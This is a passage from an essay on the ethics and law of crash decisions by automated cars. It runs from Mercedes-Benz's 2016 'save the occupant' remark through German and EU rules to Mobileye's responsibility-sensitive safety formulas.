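The rule has stranger consequences when two Mercedes cars decide together. If it applies to each car separately, their joint decision may still be a head-on collision that kills the passengers of both. If it applies to the pair, the pedestrians die whatever the cars choose. A fleet-wide rule could also mean sacrificing one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes, which Naumov and Yew think contradicts von Hugo's statement about saving even one person. They conclude that he meant the rule to apply to individual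 cars.

This may read too much into a remark at a motor show, but anyone implementing "the ones you know you can save" would need to decide what probability of saving someone counts as knowing, and von Hugo gave no figure.

### Objections and defences

Many of the first objections were about money. Jalopnik imagined an S-Class running over a child, then an orphan, then a group of sick orphans, to save the "caviar-guzzling millionaire inside". The Register suggested that the pedestrians were probably peasants anyway. Boing Boing repeated the blogger Jason Kottke's joke that the cars would drive like the "stereotypical entitled European luxury car driver".

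Beale (2017) made the serious version of this point in *Do Self-Driving Cars Reinforce Socioeconomic Inequality?*, written for the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre. She argues that people who can afford such a car would buy their safety by endangering everyone who can't. Beale grants that richer buyers have always had newer safety features, but distinguishes these from a car designed to protect its passengers by endangering others. She is right, because an airbag protects its owner without putting anyone else in more danger, whereas occupant priority moves danger from the people in the car to those outside. But the price of the car matters less than she suggests, since a cheap car with the same rule would be just as dangerous to a pedestrian, who might be richer than the person in it.

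Apart from price, the remaining objection is about consent. The British cycling site road.cc expected criticism from cycling groups and other vulnerable road users. One of its readers wrote that a car should avoid "squishy humans" and let its metal safety cage protect the occupants. Another, reacting to news that Nissan would test automated cars on British roads, said that vulnerable road users were to be crash test dummies, a job they "neither want nor voted for". The complaint was about Nissan, but it applies at least as well to a rule that puts people outside the car second. Viewpoint Vancouver's *Spare the Driver, Kill the Pedestrian* (2016) added a city planner's worry that, because automated cars work most efficiently on streets without pedestrians or cyclists, cities might marginalize both further.

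Amid its jokes, The Register made a related point about fairness, that the people being saved are often the ones who brought the fast-moving car into the situation. An occupant has chosen to travel in a heavy machine that can kill, while a pedestrian on a crossing has made no such choice. This doesn't settle every case, because someone who steps out without looking has also contributed to the danger. But it counts against a rule that favors occupants regardless of who caused the danger.

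Not all of road.cc's readers were hostile. One called the Mercedes position "actually logical" but doubted it would work in practice, because the car would have so little time to work out the risks. Others thought the car should, and probably would, simply brake in a straight line.

The most common defence was that buyers want a car that protects them. In the Fortune article *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, Morris (2016) thought the rule would make the cars more attractive. Bonnefon, whose surveys had found this preference that summer, told Business Insider that the rule might help sales and make it hard for competitors to program their cars differently. He praised Mercedes-Benz for speaking openly when other companies were silent, but warned that the backlash would be huge if someone died because of the rule.

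This is a sound prediction about the market, but it is a weak moral argument, because customers' willingness to pay for priority over other people doesn't show that a company is right to sell it to them. Morris also found von Hugo's reason "more broadly compelling", arguing that in a chaotic crash the software should prioritize the lives it has the most direct control over. But a car about to hit a pedestrian also has direct control over the pedestrian's life.

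Other defenders appealed to ownership. Stevens, in *Future safety*, quotes a Jalopnik reader: "My property does not get to determine whether I live or die". Boing Boing drew a practical argument from the same feeling, that many owners would alter the software if a car were designed to kill them in some circumstances. It said that preventing this would require letting the manufacturer or the police override the person in the car, and that criminals who could impersonate either could then do the same. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could enforce a rule of self-sacrifice on unwilling owners. It is a weaker argument against a car that accepts a slightly higher risk to its occupant to spare someone else a much higher one, because few owners would notice the difference.

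The outcry needs explaining, because surveys had suggested that people would prefer to buy a car like the one von Hugo described. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, suggests that the people who were outraged were judging other people's cars, which they wanted to minimize harm, and did not see themselves as future buyers of an automated Mercedes. This fits both the surveys and the jokes about millionaires. The scenario probably contributed too. Most survey respondents had been unwilling to sacrifice a passenger for a single pedestrian, but Car and Driver's readers encountered the rule in a story about a group of children.

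### Daimler's seven points

Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints in full the statement from Daimler, Mercedes-Benz's parent company. Only the last of its seven points is about the quotation. In it, Daimler says that a statement it made on the topic was quoted incorrectly. According to Jalopnik, the email also said that some of von Hugo's words were missing from the published interview.

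Daimler did not say which words were wrong or what the right ones were. Taylor's first report has one visible gap, an ellipsis just before "So you save the ones you know you can save". But Auto Express prints the same sentence without a break, and nothing of substance appears to be missing. A lot of context would have to be missing to reverse the meaning of "Save the one in the car".

When Jalopnik contacted Car and Driver, nobody had yet told the magazine of a problem. Jalopnik promised to add a full transcript to its article if it got one, but the article doesn't include one. Neither Taylor's first report nor the Auto Express article carries a correction. Fortune left its story up and added the company's denial on 20 October. Nobody seems to have published a recording or transcript since. Daimler would have had good reason to release one that proved a misquotation, but it may not have had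 one.

Most likely, Taylor quoted von Hugo accurately enough, but the word "policy" was too strong for what he had heard. If so, Daimler was mostly wrong to complain about the quotation but partly right to complain about the story. Nyholm writes that von Hugo himself had to retract his statements and said they had been taken out of context. In Jalopnik's account, however, a company spokesman retracts them, and von Hugo says nothing further.

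In two of the other points, Daimler denies the policy. It says that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that it has never "made a decision in favor of vehicle occupants". It adds that it aims for the highest possible level of safety for all road users.

The denial may well have been literally true, since Mercedes-Benz had no Level 4 car on sale in 2016 and did not yet have to decide whom to favour. But pedestrians could not infer from it how a car would behave. A rule of always braking in lane, or behaviour learned from driving data, can favour the occupants without anyone having decided that it should. And in an unavoidable crash, a car cannot provide "the highest possible level of safety for all road users", because the manoeuvre that is safest for one person is more dangerous for another.

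In its statement, Daimler ruled out giving occupants priority but did not say which rule its cars would follow instead. It could have answered without ranking anyone, by saying that the car brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane, that the car counts every person's risk equally, or that Daimler had not yet chosen a rule and would publish it when it did.

Another of Daimler's points is about avoiding dilemmas altogether, for example through a "risk-avoiding operating strategy". Daimler and von Hugo agree on this. The point repeats his 99% remark in more formal language and has the same gap.

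Daimler also says that German law forbids a choice that favours one person at another's expense, and that other countries have similar laws. If that is right, von Hugo's rule was illegal as well as unpopular. But the prohibition would apply equally to a rule that put pedestrians first. The car still has to follow some path, and the ban doesn't determine which. Germany was only beginning to work out what the principle meant for automated cars. The German motoring site Autohub, which had also received a cautious reply from Daimler, noted that a federal ethics commission on automated driving had started work at the end of September.

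In the two remaining points, Daimler leaves the decision to others. It calls for a broad international discussion to build a consensus, and promises to implement the legal framework and whatever is "socially acceptable". This is partly reasonable, because a carmaker has no mandate to decide whose life comes first on a public road, and von Hugo's critics had objected to a carmaker doing so. But society had no agreed view to implement. People wanted one rule for other people's cars and another for their own. Daimler doesn't say which of these would count as acceptable, or what its engineers would do if the cars were ready before there was a consensus.

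Some later work repeated the original statement despite the denial. More than a year afterward, Beale treated occupant priority as a recent declaration that still held. *All things equal*, a 2025 study of how automated-vehicle experts reason about trolley problems, still cites occupant priority as the design Mercedes-Benz has announced and presumes that the motive was commercial.

In practice, much of the decision-making stayed inside the company. Haab later told Thompson, in *The biggest issue facing future cars*, that Mercedes-Benz has an "ethical legal committee" of engineers, lawyers, experts in product liability and litigation, and ethicists, some of them from outside the company. It meets at least every two weeks, and twice a week at busy stages of a project. Engineers bring their plans to the committee, and its members watch the tests. Haab said that the committee would decide, for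 example, what future cars do about animals in the road.

Mercedes-Benz has also done some of the legal work it promised. According to its *Responsibility for technological progress*, staff from several departments went through the German traffic rules one by one and turned them into internal requirements for automated driving, because the rules were not written as instructions for a machine.

Haab gives the example of Evasive Steering Assist, which Mercedes-Benz first designed to steer away from a hazard by itself when braking would not be enough. In tests, drivers noticed the wheel moving, grabbed it, and held the car on the wrong course. Because of this reaction, the company changed the design so that the driver has to start the manoeuvre and the car only makes it more precise. Nobody had to put a value on anyone's life to make this change, but through it Mercedes-Benz employees determined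 when a Mercedes will steer around a person in its path.

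## 2016 to 2024: Whether owners, carmakers or the state may set the rule

When Daimler withdrew von Hugo's answer, it promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. That left open who should write the rule, a question philosophers and lawyers had been debating since about 2014. Some would let each owner choose, some would leave the rule to the carmaker as part of the product, and others want the state to impose one rule on every car. Germany and the European Union have since adopted rules that exclude von Hugo's answer, at least for vehicles that need no driver, but still leave carmakers a lot to decide.

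### The owner decides

Jason Millar, a Canadian philosopher who trained as an engineer, argued in 2014 that the owner should set the rule. In his example, a child trips and falls in front of a car that is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares an engineer who settles this in advance with a doctor who treats a patient without consent. The doctor may know far more medicine, but a decision about the patient's own life belongs to the patient, and a good result doesn't excuse the doctor. Engineers have no special knowledge of whether a particular passenger would rather die than kill a child.

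Millar's analogy with medical consent works for part of the choice. If a passenger is willing to hit the wall, it is hard to see why a carmaker should stop her. The analogy also helps explain why people recoil from a car that would sacrifice them without asking, since no hospital may take a kidney from an unwilling patient to save a stranger. But medical consent covers what happens to the patient's own body, and a patient who refuses to give up a kidney does not injure anyone. A car that protects its passenger may hit a child who has not consented to anything. The analogy therefore supports the owner's right to accept more danger, and perhaps to refuse certain death, but not a right to pass danger on to other people.

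In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed a knob for setting a car's moral rule. It runs from an altruistic setting, which favours other people, through an impartial one to an egoistic one, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer is responsible for offering the choice and making sure that the car carries it out. In a cost function, the knob would set the weight given to the occupant.

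Letting owners choose the setting has a legal advantage. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms somebody else to escape death, and a passenger has a better claim to that excuse than a programmer who was never in danger. But the excuse exists because people in mortal fear cannot be expected to judge calmly, and an owner who turns the knob to "egoistic" months before a crash can judge as calmly as the programmer.

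The manufacturer also keeps a larger role than it might seem. Its engineers still estimate the probabilities, put injuries and deaths on one scale, and choose the knob's range and factory setting. In the earlier example of a car that can brake straight or swerve, the car changes its manoeuvre when the weight given to the occupant passes about 1.47. Moving the knob from 1 to 1.4 therefore changes nothing in that crash, but moving it to 1.5 makes the pedestrian's risk of death fifteen times as high. No owner could know where that threshold lies, because it differs between emergencies and depends on the manufacturer's estimates.

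Patrick Lin (2014) had already argued against adjustable settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, which considered whether they would free the manufacturer from blame. He conceded their appeal, citing a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. But he argued that if the settings let a customer spare children before the elderly, or the rich before the poor, people could fault the manufacturer after a crash for offering the option.

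Lin's extreme examples make the point easy to accept, but it also applies to a plain "passengers first" setting. If a carmaker fitted a switch for turning off the brake lights, it would share the blame with any owner who used it. An owner's choice may well matter if the company offers only defensible options, but somebody still has to decide which options are defensible.

### The maker decides

Carmakers could argue that they should set the rule because they already make similar decisions. They choose a car's weight and bonnet height, which both affect how badly a pedestrian is hurt in a collision. Their engineers know what the car can detect and how well it swerves on a wet road, and they can test one rule far more thoroughly than millions of settings chosen by individual owners. Buyers who dislike a company's rule can buy from a competitor. Nick Belay, writing on the law of automated cars,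 argues that all manufacturers should adopt the same rule and always protect the passengers, because self-preservation is "both ethically neutral and societally accepted".

Belay argues too quickly from the passenger's position to the company's. People may forgive a frightened driver who swerves towards the pavement without concluding that he had a right to do it, and a carmaker that programs the same movement is neither frightened nor in danger. A car whose brakes have failed might be able to save its one occupant only by driving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian. The occupant's wish to live, however strong, doesn't give anyone permission to kill the pedestrian.

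Competition doesn't fix this, because carmakers compete for buyers, and pedestrians have no part in the sale. Bonnefon's respondents were much more willing to buy a car that protects its passengers. Concern for reputation does put some pressure on carmakers, as the outcry against Mercedes-Benz showed. But Mercedes-Benz was criticized for stating a priority, and a competitor could just as easily learn to build in the same priority without disclosing it.

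*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues, from rights and duties and from consequences, that cars should have neither personal nor compulsory ethics settings. This would prevent the worst uses of personal settings. But a car without an ethics setting still follows the thresholds and training rewards that its maker chose, so in practice the proposal leaves the decision with the maker.

### The state decides

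Gogoll and Müller made the case for a single compulsory setting in 2017. They argue that it would serve people's interests, even though people say they would not use a car that might sacrifice them, because free choice would probably create a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person gains by being selfish, but all end up worse off. Bonnefon's social dilemma has the same structure.

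Suppose that Anna and Ben each own an automated car and also go about on foot. Each will face the emergency from the brake-or-swerve example once as an occupant, with the other on foot in front of the car. With an impartial setting, the car swerves, giving its occupant a 0.20 risk of death and the pedestrian a 0.02 risk. With a selfish setting, it brakes straight, and the occupant's risk is 0.01 and the pedestrian's 0.30. Anna's total risk is her risk as an occupant, which depends on her own setting, plus her risk as a pedestrian, which depends on Ben's.

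| | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna chooses impartial | Anna 0.22, Ben 0.22 | Anna 0.50, Ben 0.03 |
| Anna chooses selfish | Anna 0.03, Ben 0.50 | Anna 0.31, Ben 0.31 |

Choosing the selfish setting lowers Anna's total by 0.19 whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If both choose it, each faces 0.31 instead of 0.22, about 40% more danger. Anna also can't reward Ben for being impartial, because she can't see his setting.

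The result doesn't depend on these particular figures. An impartial car always picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total risk, so whenever a selfish car does something different, it adds more risk for the pedestrian than it removes for the occupant. Two people who are each the occupant as often as the pedestrian therefore both face more risk with selfish cars.

But they have to swap roles about equally often. If Anna faces fewer than about 0.68 emergencies on foot for each one in her car, she is safer in a world where everyone is selfish. Somebody who drives everywhere therefore has no self-interested reason to accept the compulsory rule. A person without a car faces a risk of 0.30 in each emergency when everyone is selfish, instead of 0.02 under the rule, and has no knob to turn. Gogoll and Müller's appeal to everyone's own interest is too optimistic about people who drive everywhere, but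 the state has a better reason to act, which is to protect people without cars, who have no say in the market.

Carmakers could in principle solve Anna and Ben's problem by agreeing on an impartial setting and offering no knob. But each company would be tempted to attract customers by breaking the agreement, so the carmakers would face the same dilemma as Anna and Ben. Someone would have to enforce the agreement, most obviously the state.

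Bonnefon's surveys suggested, however, that a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers would put buyers off, at least at first. A government that orders cars to save the greater number would also be deciding in advance that some people will die for others. In Germany, that would conflict with a ruling of the country's highest court.

### The hijacked aircraft and the ethics commission

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others, even if they would probably die anyway. This violated their right to life together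 with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The court did not object on these grounds to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, but it found that the federal government lacked the power to use the military in this way.

The ruling concerns the state's deliberate killing of particular people. A carmaker is not the state, and an engineer who writes a cost function doesn't know who will be in the crash or whether anyone will die. Still, a law requiring cars to kill one person to save five would bring the state much closer to what the court prohibited.

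Germany's transport minister had appointed an ethics commission to work on such questions. It first met on 30 September 2016, the week before von Hugo's answer appeared. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included Renata Jungo Brüngger, Daimler's board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Volkswagen's head of research and development. Most of the others were professors, but the president of Germany's automobile club, the chairman of its consumer federation and a Catholic auxiliary bishop also had seats. No member came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

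The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules in June 2017, three of which deal with unavoidable crashes. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. According to Rule 8, nobody can standardise a real choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court can weigh that afterwards, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand. Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and also bans offsetting victims against one another, but it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

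The last two parts of rule 9 are in tension, as the commission's discussion shows. The commission thought that the Constitutional Court's ruling need not prohibit programs that minimise casualties, because nobody knows who the victims will be when the program is written. It compared such programs to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The program would have to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Yet the commission also refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. When several people are already in immediate danger, it found it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest, but its members could not fully agree and asked for more research.

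The "equal measure" condition is harder to satisfy than the vaccination example suggests. A car that decides by counting people will tend to spare a family of four in another vehicle and hit a lone cyclist. Over a whole fleet, people who usually travel alone would gain less than people who travel in groups, and some might gain nothing. Taken strictly, the condition would probably rule out simply counting people, though that is the most obvious way to minimise casualties.

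The commission distrusted state-imposed answers too. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. A human driver could choose to risk his own life. If software makes the choice, someone else has decided whether he dies, even if the decision is correct. The commission saw a danger of the state becoming "very paternalistic". This is close to Millar's argument for letting the owner decide, but the commission did not recommend a personal setting.

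### Who counts as uninvolved

The final sentence of rule 9 bears most directly on von Hugo's answer. It forbids people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. A car's occupants help create those risks, as does the company that built it. So the car with failed brakes may not drive onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save the person inside. A general rule of occupant priority would permit this, so it conflicts with rule 9.

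The Ethics Commission also held that nobody may oblige a driver or user to give up his own life for others, and that self-protection does not automatically rank below the protection of innocent people. On the hillside road, this seems to bar the law from requiring the car to go over the cliff. If the car brakes and stays on the road, the children may die, and it is not clear whether this counts as "sacrificing" them.

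Much also depends on who counts as uninvolved, which the commission did not settle. A man drinking coffee outside a café surely does. A woman on a pedestrian crossing is taking part in traffic, and German law often names road users and uninvolved people separately, which would leave her outside the rule. But the rule is about creating risk, and a woman on foot creates hardly any. Counting her as uninvolved fits the rule's purpose better, because the rule would otherwise fail to protect most of the pedestrians whom cars hit.

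A Daimler board member sat on the commission that ruled out the broad version of the company's safety manager's statement. But a Mercedes that always brakes hard and stays in its lane in an emergency could probably satisfy the commission, even if that design usually favours the people inside.

### What Germany's law leaves open

In July 2021 Germany enacted a law allowing vehicles without a driver, roughly Level 4, to operate regularly in areas approved by the authorities. Its dilemma clause goes back to a government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that, in translation:

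- has the avoidance and reduction of harm as its design aim;
- where harm to one or another legally protected interest is unavoidable, considers how important each interest is and puts human life first;
- where danger to one or another human life is unavoidable, gives no additional weight to anyone because of personal characteristics.

The government explained in the bill that it went no further because it thought a list of specific dilemmas would always be incomplete. It preferred a general rule that would provide a framework for "programming parameters", but somebody else would have to choose the parameters.

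Parliament took the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics from rule 9, but left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of the uninvolved. Suppose a car is heading for five people and can avoid them only by turning towards one other person. A carmaker could defend programming the car to turn by citing the duty to reduce harm, or to go straight by citing human dignity, and section 1e prohibits neither choice.

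Legal scholars disagree about how to fill the gap. Most German constitutional lawyers hold that human dignity forbids weighing one life against several, whether or not the traffic law mentions it. Iris Eisenberger reached a similar conclusion in Austria, basing it partly on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In her view, a program may not contain an instruction to kill the smaller number of people.

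Lawyers who would allow the car to turn reply that the car is comparing chances of harm, not executing anybody. They argue that when engineers write the program, no one knows who will be among the five and who will be the one, so nearly everyone has reason to prefer the rule that saves more people. They add that the state has a duty to protect life and must be able to justify the five deaths as well as the one. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the ethics commission's work on unavoidable harm, suspects that people can treat one life as equal to any number of lives only while such cases remain hypothetical.

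Others would start from the criminal law on self-defence and necessity, and ask who caused the danger. Suppose ten young people run recklessly into the road, and the car can miss them only by hitting an elderly cyclist on the hard shoulder. A car that minimises deaths hits the cyclist. On the criminal-law view, the cyclist has done nothing to lose his protection, however many people ran into the road. This answer is attractive for a court, which has months to find out who was at fault, but a car would have to work it out in under a second. A child who runs into the road also isn't responsible in the way an adult is.

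The argument that probabilities are what matter seems right up to a point, because automated cars do act on probabilities. But it is weakest when an outcome is nearly certain, and the Constitutional Court's reasoning fits those cases best. Carmakers cannot wait for scholars to agree, so until a court or parliament decides, their engineers will adopt one of these positions, either deliberately or without noticing.

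Section 1e did not clearly prohibit giving occupants priority either, because being inside the car is hardly a personal characteristic like age or sex. The government closed this gap in June 2022 with an ordinance that sets out the technical details. Under the ordinance, if the car can save its occupants only by endangering the lives of others, it must not rank protecting those others below protecting the occupants. German lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after von Hugo's remark.

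The same ordinance requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone inside or outside the car. The duty to swerve therefore does not cover the morally difficult case, in which every manoeuvre endangers someone. For that case, engineers know only that they may not rank the safety of people outside the car below that of its occupants.

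### Rules for Europe and Britain

In September 2020, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission and chaired by Bonnefon doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They proposed instead to look at how the car distributes risk all the time, and whether it reduces the disadvantage of cyclists and pedestrians, who are hurt more easily. The car's behaviour in a rare dilemma would be acceptable if it followed from a fair general pattern of distributing risk. This approach suits the way planning software works, but the report was advisory and is still not binding in 2026.

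The European Commission issued binding rules in August 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles. Like the German law, it prohibits weighting by personal characteristics. It also contains a version of the Mercedes rule, under which the protection of people outside "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" the vehicle. Under a separate point, the car's strategy should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

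Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, a comment from a Slovak law faculty, takes the clause about people outside the car to uphold the equal value of all human life. The wording is weaker than that, because it prohibits giving an occupant more weight than a person outside but not less. A car that gave its occupant half the weight of a person outside would not breach the clause, though it might fall short of the general duty to minimise risks to occupants and other road users alike.

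For a car with explicit weights, the clause can decide a case. In the brake-or-swerve example, every permitted weight makes the car swerve. But a car that always brakes in its lane has no weights to inspect. It exposes the pedestrian to the same 0.30 risk as a car that counts its occupant double, yet its maker can truthfully say that it never ranked anyone. If the clause is about the design, this car probably doesn't "subordinate" the pedestrian. If it is about the result, an approval authority couldn't tell from the code and would have to test many emergencies and compare who gets hurt.

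The ban on personal characteristics can also be hard to apply. An older pedestrian is more likely to die in a collision at a given speed, so an accurate forecast of harm would depend on age, but the car is not allowed to use age as a weight. The car is allowed to take more care with pedestrians as a group than with people in vehicles. It is less clear whether it may give one pedestrian extra room because she looks frail, although few people would object.

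The regulation applies to vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and to automated parking. It leaves Level 3 to separate United Nations rules, and Germany's ordinance is likewise limited to vehicles that need no driver. The "Mercedes rule" therefore did not apply to the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the clause about people outside in force. The amendment concerns automated parking at up to 30 km/h and requires a parking car to avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path, a demand that would be unrealistic at 100 km/h.

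Britain chose a general standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall. As of 2026, the full system is not yet in operation, and the government plans to complete it in the second half of 2027.

The comparison with a careful driver is useful for most of what a car does, such as slowing down near a school or leaving room for a cyclist, but much less useful in an unavoidable crash. Even a careful driver may have only half a second to react, and courts make allowances for that. Her reaction can't show what a company ought to choose when it has two years and a simulator to plan the car's response.

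### How much the rules take off the maker

The German and European rules relieve carmakers of one decision they had no good claim to make. A carmaker can no longer sell covered vehicles that give their occupants priority, and it need not fear that a competitor will do so lawfully. This solves part of the carmakers' own prisoner's dilemma. The rules also give Daimler's 2016 appeal to German law a firmer basis than it had at the time.

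The company still decides much of the rest. The rules don't specify how many slight injuries outside the car equal one serious injury inside it, how certain the car must be before it swerves, or whether five people count for more than one. Safety standards based on totals also don't specify how risk should be divided. The European regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users combined that is higher than with a comparable human-driven vehicle. Suppose human drivers on some network kill ten occupants and ten pedestrians in a given period, and automated vehicles would kill three occupants and twelve pedestrians. The total falls from 20 to 15, so the vehicles pass this comparison, although pedestrians are in more danger. The clause about people outside the car might not protect them, because it appears among the requirements for emergencies,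 and the extra deaths could come from ordinary choices about speed and distance.

Some of this discretion is unavoidable. A parliament can't write a cost function, and a detailed rule would soon be out of date. In 2026, the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, still counted Germany among the international pioneers in this field, and most places where automated vehicles operate have less law on the subject. Arizona's 2021 law, for instance, requires a vehicle to reach a state that lowers the risk of a crash if its system fails, but has no rule about whom to protect.

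Discretion does, however, make the manufacturer answerable for its choice. The ethics commission wanted guidance on programming these vehicles to be public and open to review by an independent body. Germany's law requires less publicity, but the manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the vehicle meets section 1e. To make that declaration honestly, the company has to decide what "reducing harm" means when the harm can only move from one person to another. It could sign the declaration whether its cars brake in their lane, weigh everyone equally or favour pedestrians, but the danger to a person crossing the road would differ under each policy.

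## 2017 to 2026: Companies turn to crash avoidance and traffic law

After the outcry over Mercedes-Benz, most companies avoided saying whom their cars would protect and wrote about preventing crashes and obeying traffic law. In June 2020, 66 companies held permits to test automated vehicles in California. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 business and technical documents from 29 of them, covering the previous five years. The researchers read each document for statements on any of 21 ethical issues, then checked their reading with a keyword search. No document described a trolley-type case, while more than half of the 238 scholarly works they reviewed for comparison mentioned the trolley problem.

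The companies accepted that some crashes would be unavoidable, but did not say what their cars would do in one. Toyota wrote that no automated system, however capable, was likely to prevent crashes entirely, and General Motors described testing its cars on "rare edge cases".

Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies favour the design strategy with the lowest liability risk, which relies on following rules and regulations, investigating crashes quickly, and installing software that avoids collisions. This makes sense for a company that expects to end up in court, because evidence that the car obeyed the law and tried to stop is a good defence. But that defence may work just as well whether the car's steering in the last half-second spared the pedestrian or the passenger, so the strategy gives a company little reason to find out which one its cars spare. None of the documents discussed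 fairness, although who bears the harm is largely a question of fairness.

Companies write such documents for investors, customers and regulators. The researchers used only files they could download and keep, which excluded blog posts and would also have excluded the talk in which Chris Urmson ranked what Google's car tries hardest not to hit. The study therefore covers what companies were willing to say formally, and the researchers found one statement that came close to an answer.

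### A delivery vehicle with nobody inside

Nuro, a Californian startup, was building small automated vehicles to deliver groceries. In *Delivering Safety* (2018), it wrote that a vehicle facing an unavoidable collision could put the safety of people, other road users and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. The company said that it could make "what's outside even safer than what's inside". Popular Science's headline, *This self-driving grocery delivery car will sacrifice itself to save pedestrians*, was more dramatic but fair.

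Nuro could say so because its vehicles carried no passengers who might be harmed as a result. Its first model, the R1, was half the size of a Toyota Corolla and could brake more sharply than a taxi passenger would like. "A lot of those problems can be solved when you remove the passenger," co-founder Dave Ferguson said in Transport Topics' *Driverless Delivery Startup Uses $92 Million to Focus on Safety*. The American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, later exempted the next model from rules on mirrors, windscreens and the reversing camera's display. That model had no seats or compartment for people, so it needed no features to protect them.

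Without an occupant, the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found in their surveys disappears, because a customer who orders groceries can lose only the groceries. Nuro's priority also matches the one that Germany's ethics commission had set out a year earlier, that human life comes before property. It doesn't determine whom to protect when the vehicle can miss a pedestrian only by hitting a cyclist, since both are people outside the vehicle. In 2024 Nuro began offering its software for robotaxis and privately owned cars, where a promise about the vehicle's contents no longer resolves the dilemma because those vehicles carry people.

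### Mobileye's formula for not causing a crash

Mobileye, which supplies driving software and hardware to carmakers, made a more general proposal in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) began with the difficulty of proving that a car is safe by driving it. They put the rate of fatal crashes with human drivers at about one per million hours, and thought the public would want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Proving this on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. Even then, a car that crashes on average once in N hours would have about a 37% chance of getting through N hours without a crash, and would then look the same as a car that never crashes.

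They proposed instead to write down what careful driving is and prove that the car does it. The law already imposes a duty of care, but "reasonable care" is not something a computer can check. A driver can't prepare for everything that other people might conceivably do, or nobody would leave the car park, so reasonable drivers make assumptions about how badly others will behave. Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, puts numbers on those assumptions. It formalises five rules:

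- Do not hit the vehicle in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way when another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another car travelling in the same direction:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

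Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. ρ is the response time of the car behind, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

The formula assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as B allows, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only as hard as b. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

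Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the car behind travels 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.125 metres while braking, while the car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

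If the gap shrinks below this, the situation is "dangerous" and the car has to respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, provided the car in front brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. If everyone drove this way and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for motion along the lane using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and shows how to carry the proof over to the code that runs the car.

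The proof is only as good as the assumptions, and changing one of them changes the gap a great deal:

| Assumption, with the others as above | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None changed | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 32.0 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |

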